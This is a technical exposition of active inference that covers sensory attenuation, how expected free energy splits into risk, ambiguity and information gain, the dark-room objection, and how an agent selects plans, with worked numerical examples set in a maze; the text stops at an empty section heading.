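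### Giving less weight to the evidence of stillness

Before a hand moves, sensory evidence correctly indicates that it is still. If the agent gives this evidence full weight, it will correct its prediction of movement, leaving little for the reflex to fulfil. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that the agent has to lower the precision of its sensory evidence while it moves, which is called sensory attenuation.

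For example, suppose the hand is at 0 cm and the prior again predicts 10 cm with a precision of 1, but only for one second. The reflex moves the hand at 1 cm per second for each centimetre of error, and beliefs settle much faster than the hand moves.

| Sensory precision | Belief at the start (cm) | Distance moved in one second (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 |

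This result assumes that the reflex has a fixed strength. In the action equation above, sensory precision also multiplies the error that drives the movement. If the agent used the same precision to correct its belief and to drive the movement, the initial drive in the three rows would be 2, 5 and 8, and attenuation would slow the hand. The argument therefore works only if attenuation weakens the error signal that corrects the belief without weakening the reflex. The anatomy that Brown and colleagues propose allows for this because a spinal route fulfils predictions, an ascending route corrects them, and each has its own precision.

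In Brown and colleagues' main simulation, an agent produced a force that it could sense in two ways. Proprioception registered only the agent's own force, while touch registered that force plus any force from outside. Sensory precision fell as the agent's own force rose, and an attenuation parameter controlled how much it fell. The researchers gave the agent a brief prior expectation that it would press. With the parameter at 6, it pressed as predicted. With the parameter at 2, the sensory evidence overrode the expectation, and the agent inferred with confidence that nothing was happening. The researchers describe this as a failure of movement and compare it to the immobility of catatonia. But when they lowered the parameter from 6 to −4, movement faded gradually, and the force at 2 was about half its maximum.

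They then simulated the force-matching task, an experiment that other researchers had run on people. As *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task* describes it, a device presses on a person's finger and the person reproduces the force, either by pressing on the finger with the other hand through a lever or by using a slider that controls a motor. People press harder with their own hand than with the slider, which suggests that a force they produce themselves feels weaker.

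The simulated agent showed the same illusion over a range of forces, and its results closely resembled the published human data. This match required the extra assumption that people report the lower end of a 90% confidence interval as the strength they feel. Attenuation makes the agent less certain of its own force, which widens the interval and reduces its lower end. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that few experiments had tested whether uncertainty makes a stimulus feel weaker.

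An agent without attenuation can still move if it is very confident in its expectations. When the researchers reduced attenuation and raised the precision of the agent's other beliefs by four log units, or about 55-fold, it pressed normally and the illusion disappeared. But it also inferred a nonexistent outside force pushing back against its finger. The reflex depends on a difference between predicted and sensed force, and when the agent treats both as very precise, it can explain the difference only by an opposing force. People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to the illusion than other people, and some of them believe that someone else controls their actions. The simulation suggests how these two observations could be connected, though the researchers did not fit it to individual patients.

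The usual explanation of the illusion is that an efference copy lets the brain predict the touch and partly cancel it. Brown and colleagues object that movement also dulls touches applied by an experimenter, even up to 400 milliseconds before the movement starts. The brain could not have predicted those touches from its own motor command, but lower precision across the whole sensory channel would dull them too.

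### Why present error is not enough for planning

The action equation responds to the error between the current observation and the current belief, but has no term for what the agent would observe if it acted differently. In the maze, an agent that predicts it will be in the left arm goes there, even though a detour to the cue would tell it where the food is. Not knowing where the food is produces no sensory error that the agent could cancel by moving. To recognize the detour's value, the agent would have to compare the observations that different plans would bring, and it cannot use F to do this.

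Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, call reflex-driven active inference "mere active inference" and distinguish it from planning, which requires a generative model that includes the consequences of action. Mere active inference can still produce elaborate behaviour. In a handwriting simulation they describe, a sequence of internal states pulls the agent's finger from one point to the next, and the path looks like joined-up letters. In 2009, Friston and colleagues taught an agent to solve the mountain-car problem, where a car with a weak engine has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to climb to it. In both cases the agent's model already contained the route, and the agent followed it without comparing it with others.

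### From a discrete choice to a continuous movement

The discrete models used for planning can select "look left" but don't specify how hard the eye muscles should pull. Mixed models put a discrete model on top of a continuous one. In *The graphical brain*, each discrete outcome selects a short continuous trajectory, so behaviour becomes a series of smooth movements with a decision before each.

*The Discrete and Continuous Brain* works this out for eye movements. The discrete model gives each possible target location a probability, and the average of the locations, weighted by these probabilities, becomes the prior for the continuous model. If the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to looking 10 degrees left and 0.1 to looking 10 degrees right, the prior is 8 degrees left. The continuous model treats this point as attracting the eyes and predicts the sensations of moving there. Reflexes then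 move the eyes to produce those sensations.

Information also flows upward, from the continuous model to the discrete one. Over the next 250 milliseconds, the continuous model adds up the evidence for each target from what the eyes sense. The discrete model receives the result as an observation before the next decision. In a simulation with three targets, the agent updated its beliefs every 250 milliseconds, and each eye movement took about 100 milliseconds. The paper suggests that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, converts decisions into target locations, but it calls its assignments of computations to brain areas speculative.

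The discrete level can also choose a route. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* describes a simulated hand that has to reach a sphere. The agent scores several sequences of attracting points by expected free energy. It places one point midway to the sphere and the next on the sphere.

Decisions and movements can overlap in such a model. Priorelli, Stoianov and Pezzulo (2025), in *Embodied decisions as active inference*, simulated a three-joint arm that had to reach whichever of two targets would receive more of 15 cues. The cues appeared one at a time, and the arm could move before the last one. The arm followed a weighted average of the movements toward each target, so it set off between them while the agent was uncertain. Its path deviated more from a straight line when the early cues were misleading (126 on average, over 100 trials) than when they were balanced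 (88) or helpful (57). People's hand movements show the same pattern in similar tasks.

The agent could also treat its own movement as evidence about which target was correct, so a hand already heading left made it more confident in the left target and led it to commit. Over 100 trials with balanced early cues, it changed its choice 29 times when the targets were close together and 8 times when they were far apart. With balanced cues, it traded off speed and accuracy better than a model that decided first and then moved, but misleading early cues could lock it into the wrong choice. Priorelli and colleagues matched their results to human findings only qualitatively and left fitting the model to people's data for later work.

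Some agents don't need the continuous layer. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) argues that modellers can avoid mixed models by treating the available actions as a discrete set, each with its own transition matrix. This works in the maze because the agent reaches a destination just by choosing it.

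## Scoring plans under uncertainty about future states and observations

After smelling food on the left, the agent in the maze can go to the left arm, the right arm or the cue location. Expected free energy, G, scores each plan by how much the agent would like what it finds and how much it would learn, and a lower score is better. Each plan here is a single move, but for a longer plan the agent adds up G over the steps.

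### From F to G

F is the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s) over the agent's belief. To score a plan π, the agent starts instead from q(s|π), its prediction of the state the plan will lead to. It averages over the observations that might follow as well as over the states. In place of p(o,s) it uses the product of two probabilities. One is q(s|o,π), what the agent would believe about the state after observing o. The other is p_C(o), the probability of o under the preference distribution. This gives

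G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π) − ln p_C(o)]

where E is an average over the predicted states and observations. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* defines G this way for a single step, with an extra term, novelty, for agents that are still learning their model.

The first two terms compare the agent's belief before and after the observation. Their average is minus the information gain, which is the KL divergence between the two beliefs averaged over the observations the agent might make. G therefore splits into

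G(π) = −E[ln p_C(o)] − E[D[q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π)]]

or minus the expected log preference, minus the information gain. A plan scores well if it is likely to bring preferred observations or to change what the agent believes.

Bayes' rule leads to a second form. It says that q(s|o,π) = p(o|s) · q(s|π) / q(o|π), so the difference ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π) equals ln q(o|π) − ln p(o|s). Substituting this into the definition gives

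G(π) = E[ln q(o|π) − ln p_C(o)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

= D[q(o|π)‖p_C(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

The first term of the last line is risk, the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the entropy of the observations that each state produces, averaged over the predicted states. Comparing the two forms shows that information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Computing this difference is often the easiest way to calculate information gain.

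Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal when preferences concern observations. Their proof assumes that predictions obey Bayes' rule exactly. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out that the literature often applies the rule to a mix of terms from the agent's model and its approximate belief, which are different distributions. They avoid this by defining one "forecast" distribution for everything the agent predicts and a separate "target" distribution for everything it wants.

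### Preferences over states

An agent may care about a hidden state rather than an observation, as a patient cares about being healthy more than about a normal test result. Da Costa and colleagues start from this version, in which risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred states, and ambiguity stays the same. The two kinds of risk are related by

D[q(s|π)‖p_C(s)] = D[q(o|π)‖p_C(o)] + E[D[q(s|o,π)‖p_C(s|o)]]

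The last, extra term compares what the agent would infer from an observation with what it would infer if states occurred as often as it would like. This term is never negative, so G based on states is at least as high as G based on the observations those states would produce.

Suppose the agent plans to enter the left arm, which is the correct one with probability 0.7, and its preference distribution gives 0.8 to being in the correct arm and 0.2 to being in the wrong one. The risk over states is 0.028 nats. The correct arm delivers food 90% of the time and the wrong arm 10%, so the preferences imply a probability of 0.74 for food, while the agent predicts food with probability 0.66. The risk over observations is therefore 0.016 nats. The extra term equals the difference between the two risks, 0.012 nats.

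That gap is small, and Da Costa and colleagues treat it as roughly zero when they move from one form to the other, but it can still change which plan scores best. If two jars of food taste the same but only one is nourishing, an agent with preferences over tastes scores them equally, while an agent with preferences over states chooses the nourishing one. Da Costa and colleagues recommend preferences over observations when the agent does not yet know its model, because the agent may not have settled which states exist.

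Another problem with moving between the forms is that some preferences over observations correspond to no preferences over states, as Champion and colleagues show. In their example, one state produces the first of two observations with probability 0.6 and the other produces it with probability 0.4. No mixture of these states can produce it 80% of the time, and solving for the mixture gives the impossible probabilities 2 and −1. The strong preference in the maze has the same problem. At c = 2, the preference makes food 55 times as probable as an empty arm, but even the correct arm yields food only nine times as often as it yields nothing. An agent with this preference can use the score based on observations, but no distribution over states would reproduce the preference.

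### Three kinds of uncertainty

The terms of G separate kinds of uncertainty that everyday language runs together.

| Uncertainty about | Example in the maze | Term of G |
|---|---|---|
| Which state holds | Which side the food is on | Information gain |
| What a known state will produce | Whether the correct arm will deliver this time | Ambiguity |
| Whether the outcome will be a preferred one | Whether the next observation will be food | Risk, or expected log preference |

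Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2018), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, illustrate the first kind of uncertainty with a bird that flies to a vantage point to find out where its prey is before it hunts. The bird can remove this uncertainty by looking, but not the second kind, because a state that produces observations at random will keep doing so however well the bird knows it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention that economists use "ambiguity" and "risk" differently. In economics, "ambiguity" means that the odds are unknown and "risk" means that they are known, whereas in active inference the chance that remains when the state is known counts as ambiguity.

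Three lunch options show how the terms interact. An agent's preference distribution assigns probability 0.8 to getting a meal and 0.2 to getting nothing. The agent can take a meal from a plate, use a vending machine that randomly delivers a meal 80% of the time, or open a sealed box that has a 0.8 probability of already containing a meal.

| Option | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
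| Vending machine | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Sealed box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine and the box offer the same chance of a meal, and both match the preference distribution exactly, so neither carries any risk. But the agent learns about a hidden state, the box's contents, by opening the box, whereas it learns nothing from the machine's failures. The agent ranks the box above even the certain meal because the 0.5 nats of information it gains outweigh the expected log preference it gives up. G weights a nat of information the same as a nat of preference, even if the agent has no use for the information afterwards.

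Whether uncertainty is of the first or second kind depends on how the agent's model describes the world. If the model included a hidden state for the machine's inner workings that determined each delivery in advance, the machine would score the same as the box.

### The maze in numbers

The agent assigns probability 0.7 to the left side, so it predicts food with probability 0.66 in the left arm and 0.34 in the right arm. Finding food in the left arm would raise its belief in the left side from 0.7 to 0.95, a KL divergence of 0.210 nats, and finding the arm empty would lower it to 0.21, a divergence of 0.521 nats. The information gain is 0.66 × 0.210 + 0.34 × 0.521 = 0.316 nats. The right arm has the same information gain, since food in one arm is as informative as its absence in the other. The cue removes all uncertainty about the side, so its information gain is the entropy of the current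 belief, 0.611 nats.

Food has a log preference of +c and an empty arm has −c, so the expected log preference is (0.66 − 0.34)c = 0.32c for the left arm and −0.32c for the right. It is zero for the cue. Adding the information gain gives −G, apart from a constant that all plans share. A softmax of −G then gives each plan's probability.

| Plan | −G at c = 0.5 | Probability | −G at c = 2 | Probability |
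|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 0.476 | 0.35 | 0.956 | 0.50 |
| Right arm | 0.156 | 0.25 | −0.324 | 0.14 |
| Cue location | 0.611 | 0.40 | 0.611 | 0.36 |

The constant comes from rescaling the preferences to sum to one. It is 1.448 at c = 0.5 and 2.254 at c = 2, and it cancels in the softmax. With the constant included, G for the left arm at c = 0.5 is 1.448 − 0.476 = 0.972. The other form gives the same total, with a risk of 0.647 and an ambiguity of 0.325.

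The agent favours reading the cue first when its preference for food is weak, and going straight to the left arm when that preference is strong. The two plans tie at c = 0.92, where food is about 6.3 times as probable as an empty arm under the preference distribution. Reading the cue would raise the probability of finding food from 0.66 to 0.9, which benefits an agent with a strong preference most. But the agent would get the food on its second move, and a one-step score counts only the information gained on the first. The agent has to plan further ahead for the score to include the food.

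The probabilities are also close together. At c = 0.5 the agent goes to the right arm a quarter of the time, although going left is better in one respect and no worse in any other. A precision parameter, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the agent favours plans with better scores.

### What remains when terms are removed

Da Costa and colleagues present several established theories of choice as special cases of G. The table shows how they differ in the maze, listing each theory's score at c = 0.5 with the shared constant omitted. Higher scores are better.

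| Score | Left arm | Right arm | Cue location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score (−G) | 0.476 | 0.156 | 0.611 |
| Information gain only | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.611 |
| Minus risk only | 0.801 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Expected log preference only | 0.160 | −0.160 | 0 |

If the agent likes all observations equally, the plans' scores differ only in expected information gain. Statisticians use the same quantity in optimal experimental design, where they choose the experiment they expect to be most informative. *Active Inference with People* (2026) applies G to experiments on human participants. Each "plan" is an experimental design, and its score is the sum of the information expected from the participant's response and the log preference for that response, which the paper interprets as a reward function.

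An agent that ignores ambiguity minimises only risk. This is KL control, an engineering method for systems whose states the controller can observe. In the maze, it favours the left arm even at c = 0.5, because the 0.325 nats of ambiguity in each arm no longer count against that arm. So at this strength of preference, the full-G agent goes to the cue because of ambiguity. KL control also tries to match a distribution rather than get the best outcome as often as possible. In the lunch example, it would choose the vending machine over the certain meal, because the machine delivers exactly the preferred 80%.

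Without any term for information, the agent maximises expected log preference, which is expected utility with log preference as the utility. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) places game theory, optimal control and reinforcement learning under this case. An agent that uses the full G does the same once it has nothing left to learn. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of the maze, the agent reads a cue that points right and then scores one more move. Its log preferences are 3 for a reward, 1 for a loss and 2 for neither, and the correct arm pays off 98% of the time. Because the agent already knows which side is correct, its choice depends only on expected log preference. It chooses the right arm with probability 0.52, the left with 0.08 and each of the other two locations with 0.20.

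The fact that the theories are special cases of G shows what G adds to expected utility, but it does not make G a better guide to action than any of them. A utility function assigns a fixed value to each outcome. In the maze, the cue is worth 0.611 nats on the first visit and nothing on the second, though the agent sees the same thing both times, because the agent's belief has changed. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* concludes that no agent could learn a fixed rule that maps observations to G, because the correct rule would change as the agent learned.

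### Whether noise attracts the agent

An agent that values information might waste time on anything unpredictable, such as static on a television. For example, suppose an agent likes black and white equally, does not know which side the food is on, and can look at one of three screens. The first is always white. The second shows black or white at random. The third shows black if the food is on the left and white if it is on the right.

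| Screen | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always white | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Random | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Shows the food's side | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The random screen is as unpredictable as the informative one, but its ambiguity cancels the value of that unpredictability. The agent therefore prefers the informative screen and is indifferent between the random screen and a blank one. So noise that enters through the A matrix, which links states to observations, does not attract the agent. An agent that did not yet know the screen was random might watch it for a while to learn the probabilities of what it shows.

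Noise can attract the agent if it enters through the B matrix instead. Suppose the model gives the second screen a hidden colour that changes at random at every step, and the screen displays that colour accurately. The flashes look the same as before, but each one now resolves uncertainty about a hidden state, so watching brings 0.693 nats of information at every step, however long the agent watches. The definition of G does not prevent this, so the agent avoids it only if its model treats the flashes as observation noise.

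G also treats noise differently when preferences concern states, because no matching reduction in risk then cancels the ambiguity. A noisy place therefore scores worse than a quiet one that the agent likes equally. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated such an agent on a grid of 25 squares, with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random. The agent received a correct reading of a source when standing on it and a 50/50 random reading anywhere else. Its preferences were flat except for a low probability on running out of energy.

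The active inference agent went to one food source and stayed near it. As the researchers made its choices less random, it lived longer but moved around less, and the entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. They compared it with an agent that tries to keep as many future paths open as possible. At a setting where the two had similar lifespans, the active inference agent travelled between food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, and the other agent did so 13.3 times.

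Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that standing by a source reduced both risk and ambiguity. By their formula, every square without food carried an extra ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of ambiguity, because the agent received one more random reading there, with two equally likely values. This extra ambiguity comes from representing missing information as a random reading. Had the sensors shown nothing away from the food, there would have been no noise and ambiguity would have been zero on every square, although the agent would have learned no more. The researchers expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a richer environment, where there is more to be uncertain about.

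*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that active inference favours observations that are both informative and predictable. Predictability has no value of its own in the score based on preferences over observations, as the tie between the blank and random screens shows. It does have value if p_C(o) is defined as the agent's own prediction of what it will see. Risk is then zero by definition, and G reduces to ambiguity. An agent with that score would have no reason to leave any place without noise, even an empty one.

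### The dark-room objection

One objection to the idea that living things try to minimise surprise is that they should then look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Thornton, Friston and Clark set out this objection in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated it, and takes the fact that such a room has little appeal as evidence that perception and action have purposes other than minimising surprise.

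The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how varied an agent's sensations are from how improbable they are under a model that includes inherited expectations, such as being fed and hydrated. Long periods in the dark are improbable under a person's model, so the room is surprising even though nothing happens in it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room.

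Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), argue that this reply explains too much. They say it is either false, because people do not really predict how long they will stay in rooms, or trivially true. In the second case, people would dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute from the 1950s, when B. F. Skinner explained activities such as talking to oneself as "self-reinforcing". Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation fits any behaviour and so explains nothing.

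They also reject the simpler answer that hunger would drive people out of a dark room. Hunger gets steadily and predictably worse until the person dies, so an agent whose only goal was to predict its sensations well would have no reason to leave.

This last argument works against an agent that minimises prediction error, but not against one that minimises G. In the dark room the agent predicts a single observation with certainty, so ambiguity and information gain are both zero, and G is −ln p_C(dark). If the preference distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.01, each step in the room adds 4.6 nats to G, however well the agent predicts it. Hunger also adds to G even when the agent predicts it accurately, because the agent compares outcomes with its preferences.

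In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues base their reply on information gain. An agent that plans ahead will accept some surprise now to reduce its uncertainty, which draws it out of the room and towards new experiences. They consider this more than a redefinition of surprise because it leads to specific predictions, such as where people will look next. They admit that the theory may never explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They see the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, not as a testable hypothesis itself.

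The formula partly supports their reply. With flat preferences over observations, the dark room never beats a place where the agent can learn something. But once the agent knows its surroundings, information gain falls to zero everywhere, and the room scores as well as anywhere else. Only preferences can then make the agent leave. People also leave dark rooms they know well, so curiosity cannot fully explain why they leave. Sun and Firestone's charge of triviality applies to the part of the explanation that relies on preferences, because a modeller who can choose any preference distribution can make an agent leave the room or stay in it.

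*The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want*, a forum post, offers another solution. An agent can immediately change only its present action, not its future sensations, so it chooses the action that is least surprising now. If it prefers food to darkness, it will find walking towards the food less surprising, even if it can't predict what lies behind the door. In the same way, the discrete theory gives plans with low G a high prior probability. The agent still needs preferences, because they make walking towards the food unsurprising.

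### Wanting and expecting

The answer to the dark room problem depends on treating one distribution as both a preference and a belief. Da Costa and colleagues describe this distribution as an optimism bias in the agent's model. The objection is that people often want things they do not expect to happen, such as winning a lottery, and expect outcomes they would rather avoid.

Sun and Firestone illustrate the problem with a thirsty person. Common sense explains drinking by a desire to quench thirst and a belief that water will do so. Theories based on prediction replace both with a single state, a prediction that the person is drinking. The person can remove the mismatch between this prediction and a dry mouth either by finding water or by giving up the prediction. Giving it up is often easier, so these theories have to explain why people drink instead.

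One answer is that some predictions cannot be revised. Drawing on the philosopher Colin Klein, Sun and Firestone reply that people do revise them, for example when the water is unsafe, or during a religious fast or hunger strike. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a description of whatever people do.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that predictions resist revision to different degrees because they differ in precision. Some predictions about the body's needs are very precise from birth. Other predictions become precise through repetition, as habits do, or through the influence of parents and peers. No fixed ranking decides which prevails, so a hunger striker's commitment can override the prediction of eating. This explains how goals might compete, but the theory needs an independent way to measure precision. Otherwise a modeller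 can infer from the hunger strike that the commitment was more precise, and then use that precision to explain the strike.

*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the word "optimism" because an agent that typically lives in the dark would expect darkness just as firmly, and nobody would call that expectation optimistic.

In the discrete theory, the agent does not face the choice that Sun and Firestone describe. Observations change its beliefs about hidden states, but in most models they leave C untouched, so it cannot get rid of a preference by revising it. The maze also shows that the agent keeps its preferences separate from its expectations and, as a person might, wants food more than it expects it. At c = 2, the preference distribution gives food a probability of 0.78, while the agent's forecast for the next move, averaged over the three plans with the probabilities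 from the softmax, gives it 0.38.

That defence weakens the claim that desire is a kind of belief. Champion and colleagues trace the confusion to notation, since many papers write P(o) for both the preference distribution and the probability of an observation under the generative model. The probability of an observation changes whenever the agent learns something about the current state, while the preference distribution usually stays fixed, so the two cannot in general be the same distribution. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep preferences out of the generative model, and their agent chooses without treating preferences as beliefs.

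In active inference, an agent that gives a plan a high probability expects to carry it out, and it usually makes that expectation true by acting. The forum post defends the theory on these grounds. Someone who is cold and predicts being warm soon is making a sensible forecast if they are about to go indoors. Only beliefs about the future can fulfil themselves in this way. The post's author once wrongly thought he still had food in his mouth, and he bit down on nothing rather than putting more food in to make the belief true.

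This makes an intention a reasonable example of a belief that guides action, but it does not explain the preference behind the intention. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* observes that variational inference does not determine which reference distribution an agent should use, although the agent's behaviour depends on that choice. Expected utility theory also leaves the choice of utilities open. In both cases, a model that reproduces someone's choices is stronger evidence if the researcher has measured the person's preferences separately, or fitted them to one set of choices and used them to predict another.

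## Choosing an action, observing the result and revising the model

The agent's belief over plans combines its habits, how well each plan fits the observations so far, and each plan's expected free energy:

q(π) = softmax(ln E(π) − F(π) − γG(π))

E(π) is the probability that habit alone gives the plan. F(π) is the variational free energy of the observations so far, which the agent calculates as if it were following that plan. G(π) scores the plan's future, and the precision γ sets the weight given to differences in G between plans.

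The formula is Bayes' rule applied to plans. Habit and expected free energy form a prior, P(π) = softmax(ln E(π) − γG(π)). F(π) is close to the surprise of the observations under the plan, so exp(−F(π)) is close to their probability. Multiplying the prior by exp(−F(π)) and rescaling gives the formula. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* derives the same combination of a prior and F by finding the belief over plans that minimises the total free energy. Van Oostrum and colleagues observe that "prior" is a loose term here, because G changes with each new observation.

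Published versions of the formula differ. In 2017 Friston and colleagues used −F − γG, without habits, and *Unveiling the Aha! moment* also drops γ. Da Costa and colleagues use only −G in their main text, but a footnote gives −ln E − F − G, which read literally would make habitual plans less likely. An appendix by van Oostrum and colleagues gives −ln E + G + F, with every sign reversed, although their main text uses −G. In any notation, a higher E, a lower F or a lower G should make a plan more probable.

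### Habit, fit and precision

Suppose the agent in the maze has smelled food on the left and has a weak preference for food (c = 0.5). It has gone straight to the left arm many times before, so its prior probability from habit is 0.6 for that plan and 0.2 for each of the other two.

| Habit | Precision | Left arm | Right arm | Cue location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
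| None | 4 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Left arm | 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Left arm | 4 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

With the habit, the left arm is the most probable move even though the cue has the better score. Higher precision reduces the habit's influence, because γ multiplies G but not ln E. The cue becomes more probable than the left arm only when γ is above about 8.

This table omits F because it is the same for all three plans before the first move. F matters later if the agent keeps no record of its own actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) gives one algorithm for such agents and another for agents that know what they did. If an agent without a record reads the cue, any plan that began with the left arm gives that observation a probability of zero, so the plan's F is infinite and the agent rules it out. An agent that remembers going to the cue considers only plans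 that begin there. These plans fit the past equally well, so F is the same for all of them and cancels when the agent compares them.

Van Oostrum and colleagues always calculate G from the actions the agent actually took. They conclude that F can then affect the next action only when habit links past actions to future ones. For example, suppose an agent nearly always repeats its first move. Under its habits, "left, left" and "right, right" each have probability 0.45, and each mixed plan has probability 0.05. The agent no longer knows which way it moved first, but what it now sees is nine times as likely after a move to the left as after a move to the right. It infers with probability 0.9 that it went left, and so assigns probability 0.82 to going left next.

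The agent can also infer its own precision. In the 2017 model, γ is 1/β, and the agent updates β by the rule

β = β₀ + Σ (q(π) − q₀(π)) · G(π)

where β₀ is the starting value and q₀ is the belief over plans without F. The sum is the change in average G that the observations bring about. Suppose two plans have a G of 1 and 2, and γ starts at 1. Without F, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the average G is 1.27. If the observations raise the better plan to 0.9, the average falls to 1.10, β falls from 1 to 0.83, and γ rises to 1.20. The agent repeats the calculation with the new γ until the values settle.

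Precision therefore rises when the agent turns out to be on a better course than it had assumed. Friston and colleagues compare this signal to a reward prediction error and propose that dopamine encodes precision, an idea that researchers had already begun to test in people. In this model the update depends entirely on F, so if F is the same for every plan, q and q₀ are identical and precision does not change.

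### One action from many plans

A plan may cover several actions, but the agent takes only one before it observes and plans again. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent draws a plan at random according to q(π), carries out the first action and discards the rest of the plan. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent takes the action with the highest total probability across all plans.

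The choice of rule can greatly affect what the agent does. In van Oostrum and colleagues' maze, the agent starts without knowing where the reward is and considers 16 plans of two moves each. The probabilities of plans with the same first move add up to 0.30 for going to the cue location, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying in the centre. An agent that picks the first move with the largest total always goes to the cue, while one that draws a plan according to its probability does so on 30% of trials.

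The same figures show why the agent has to discard the rest of its plan. The most probable single plan, at 0.09, is to go to the cue and stay there. Going to the cue and then into the left arm has a probability of 0.08, as does going to the cue and then into the right arm. A fixed plan can't depend on what the cue shows, so under either of these two plans the agent expects to choose the wrong arm half the time. Once it has read the cue, it scores the remaining moves again and favours the correct arm. When it first scored its plans, it did not account for being able to use the cue in this way.

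In 2014 Friston and colleagues likened drawing actions from beliefs to Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws one guess about the rewards from its beliefs and acts as if that guess were true. The randomness in Thompson sampling comes from uncertainty about the world, so it fades as the agent learns. An active inference agent that draws its plans from its beliefs, by contrast, keeps choosing inferior ones as long as γ is low, even after it has learned the rewards.

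### Whether preferences colour beliefs about the present

To form a single belief about the hidden state, the agent averages the beliefs it holds under its separate plans:

q(sₜ) = Σ q(sₜ|π) · q(π)

Preferences affect G, and G affects q(π), so the agent's preferences could influence its beliefs. They certainly influence its predictions. Before its first move, the agent expects to be in the left arm at the next step with probability 0.35 if c = 0.5 and 0.50 if c = 2. This prediction of its own behaviour is accurate if the agent draws its actions from the same distribution.

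An agent that remembers its actions has the same belief about the present under every plan, so the weights don't affect that belief. In the maze, its belief that the food is on the left stays at 0.7 however hungry it is.

An agent's preferences can influence its beliefs about the world when it has no record of its actions. Suppose it has entered one of the two arms without knowing which, and had no smell to guide it. It prefers the left arm because the sun will warm it later, and this gives the left-arm plan a probability of 0.8. The agent then believes with probability 0.8 that it is in the left arm, though it has sensed nothing to indicate this. If it finds food, it infers that the food is on the left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An agent that liked both arms equally would keep this probability at 0.5, so the preference for warmth has changed the belief about where the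 food is.

If the agent draws its actions from q(π), it goes left 80% of the time in this situation, so its belief of 0.74 is correct rather than wishful thinking. The belief is wrong when the weights no longer match the behaviour that produced the present state. That could happen if the agent's preferences changed after it moved, or if something missing from its model blocked the move.

*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* applies this to an agent that has to infer whether it is speaking or listening to a voice. If the agent is confident about its plan and its sensory evidence is imprecise, its belief about what is happening comes mostly from the plan. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* adds a separate hidden state that makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are, as when someone expects to catch fish in a polluted river, because averaging over plans doesn't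 produce a general optimism about the world. *Generalised free energy and active inference* lets preferences influence beliefs in another way, by making them part of the generative model.

### The rest of the turn

If the agent in the maze goes to the cue and the cue reads left, its belief that the food is on the left rises from 0.7 to 1. Visiting either arm would then give it no more information about the food's side, so the arms differ only in how well they meet its preferences. The expected log preference at c = 0.5 is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4 for the left arm and −0.4 for the right. If the agent can choose only between the arms, it picks the left with probability 0.69 at γ = 1 and 0.96 at γ = 4. If it can also stay and read the cue again, these probabilities fall to 0.47 and 0.80.

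Even without that third option, an agent that draws its action at γ = 1 enters the wrong arm 31% of the time. These errors cancel the benefit of the cue, so the agent finds food on 65% of trials, slightly less than the 66% it would get by ignoring the cue and always following the smell. At γ = 4 it finds food on 87% of trials, and an agent that always takes the most probable action finds it on 90%.

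The whole loop runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an observation.
2. For each plan, it updates its beliefs about past, present and future states by minimising F, and keeps the resulting value of F.
3. For each plan, it predicts the coming states and observations and calculates G.
4. It combines E, F and G into a belief over plans. If precision is variable, it updates γ and repeats this step until both settle.
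5. It uses the belief over plans to choose one action, carries it out and returns to step 1.
6. When the trial ends, it revises its model and starts the next trial with the new version.

### Learning by counting

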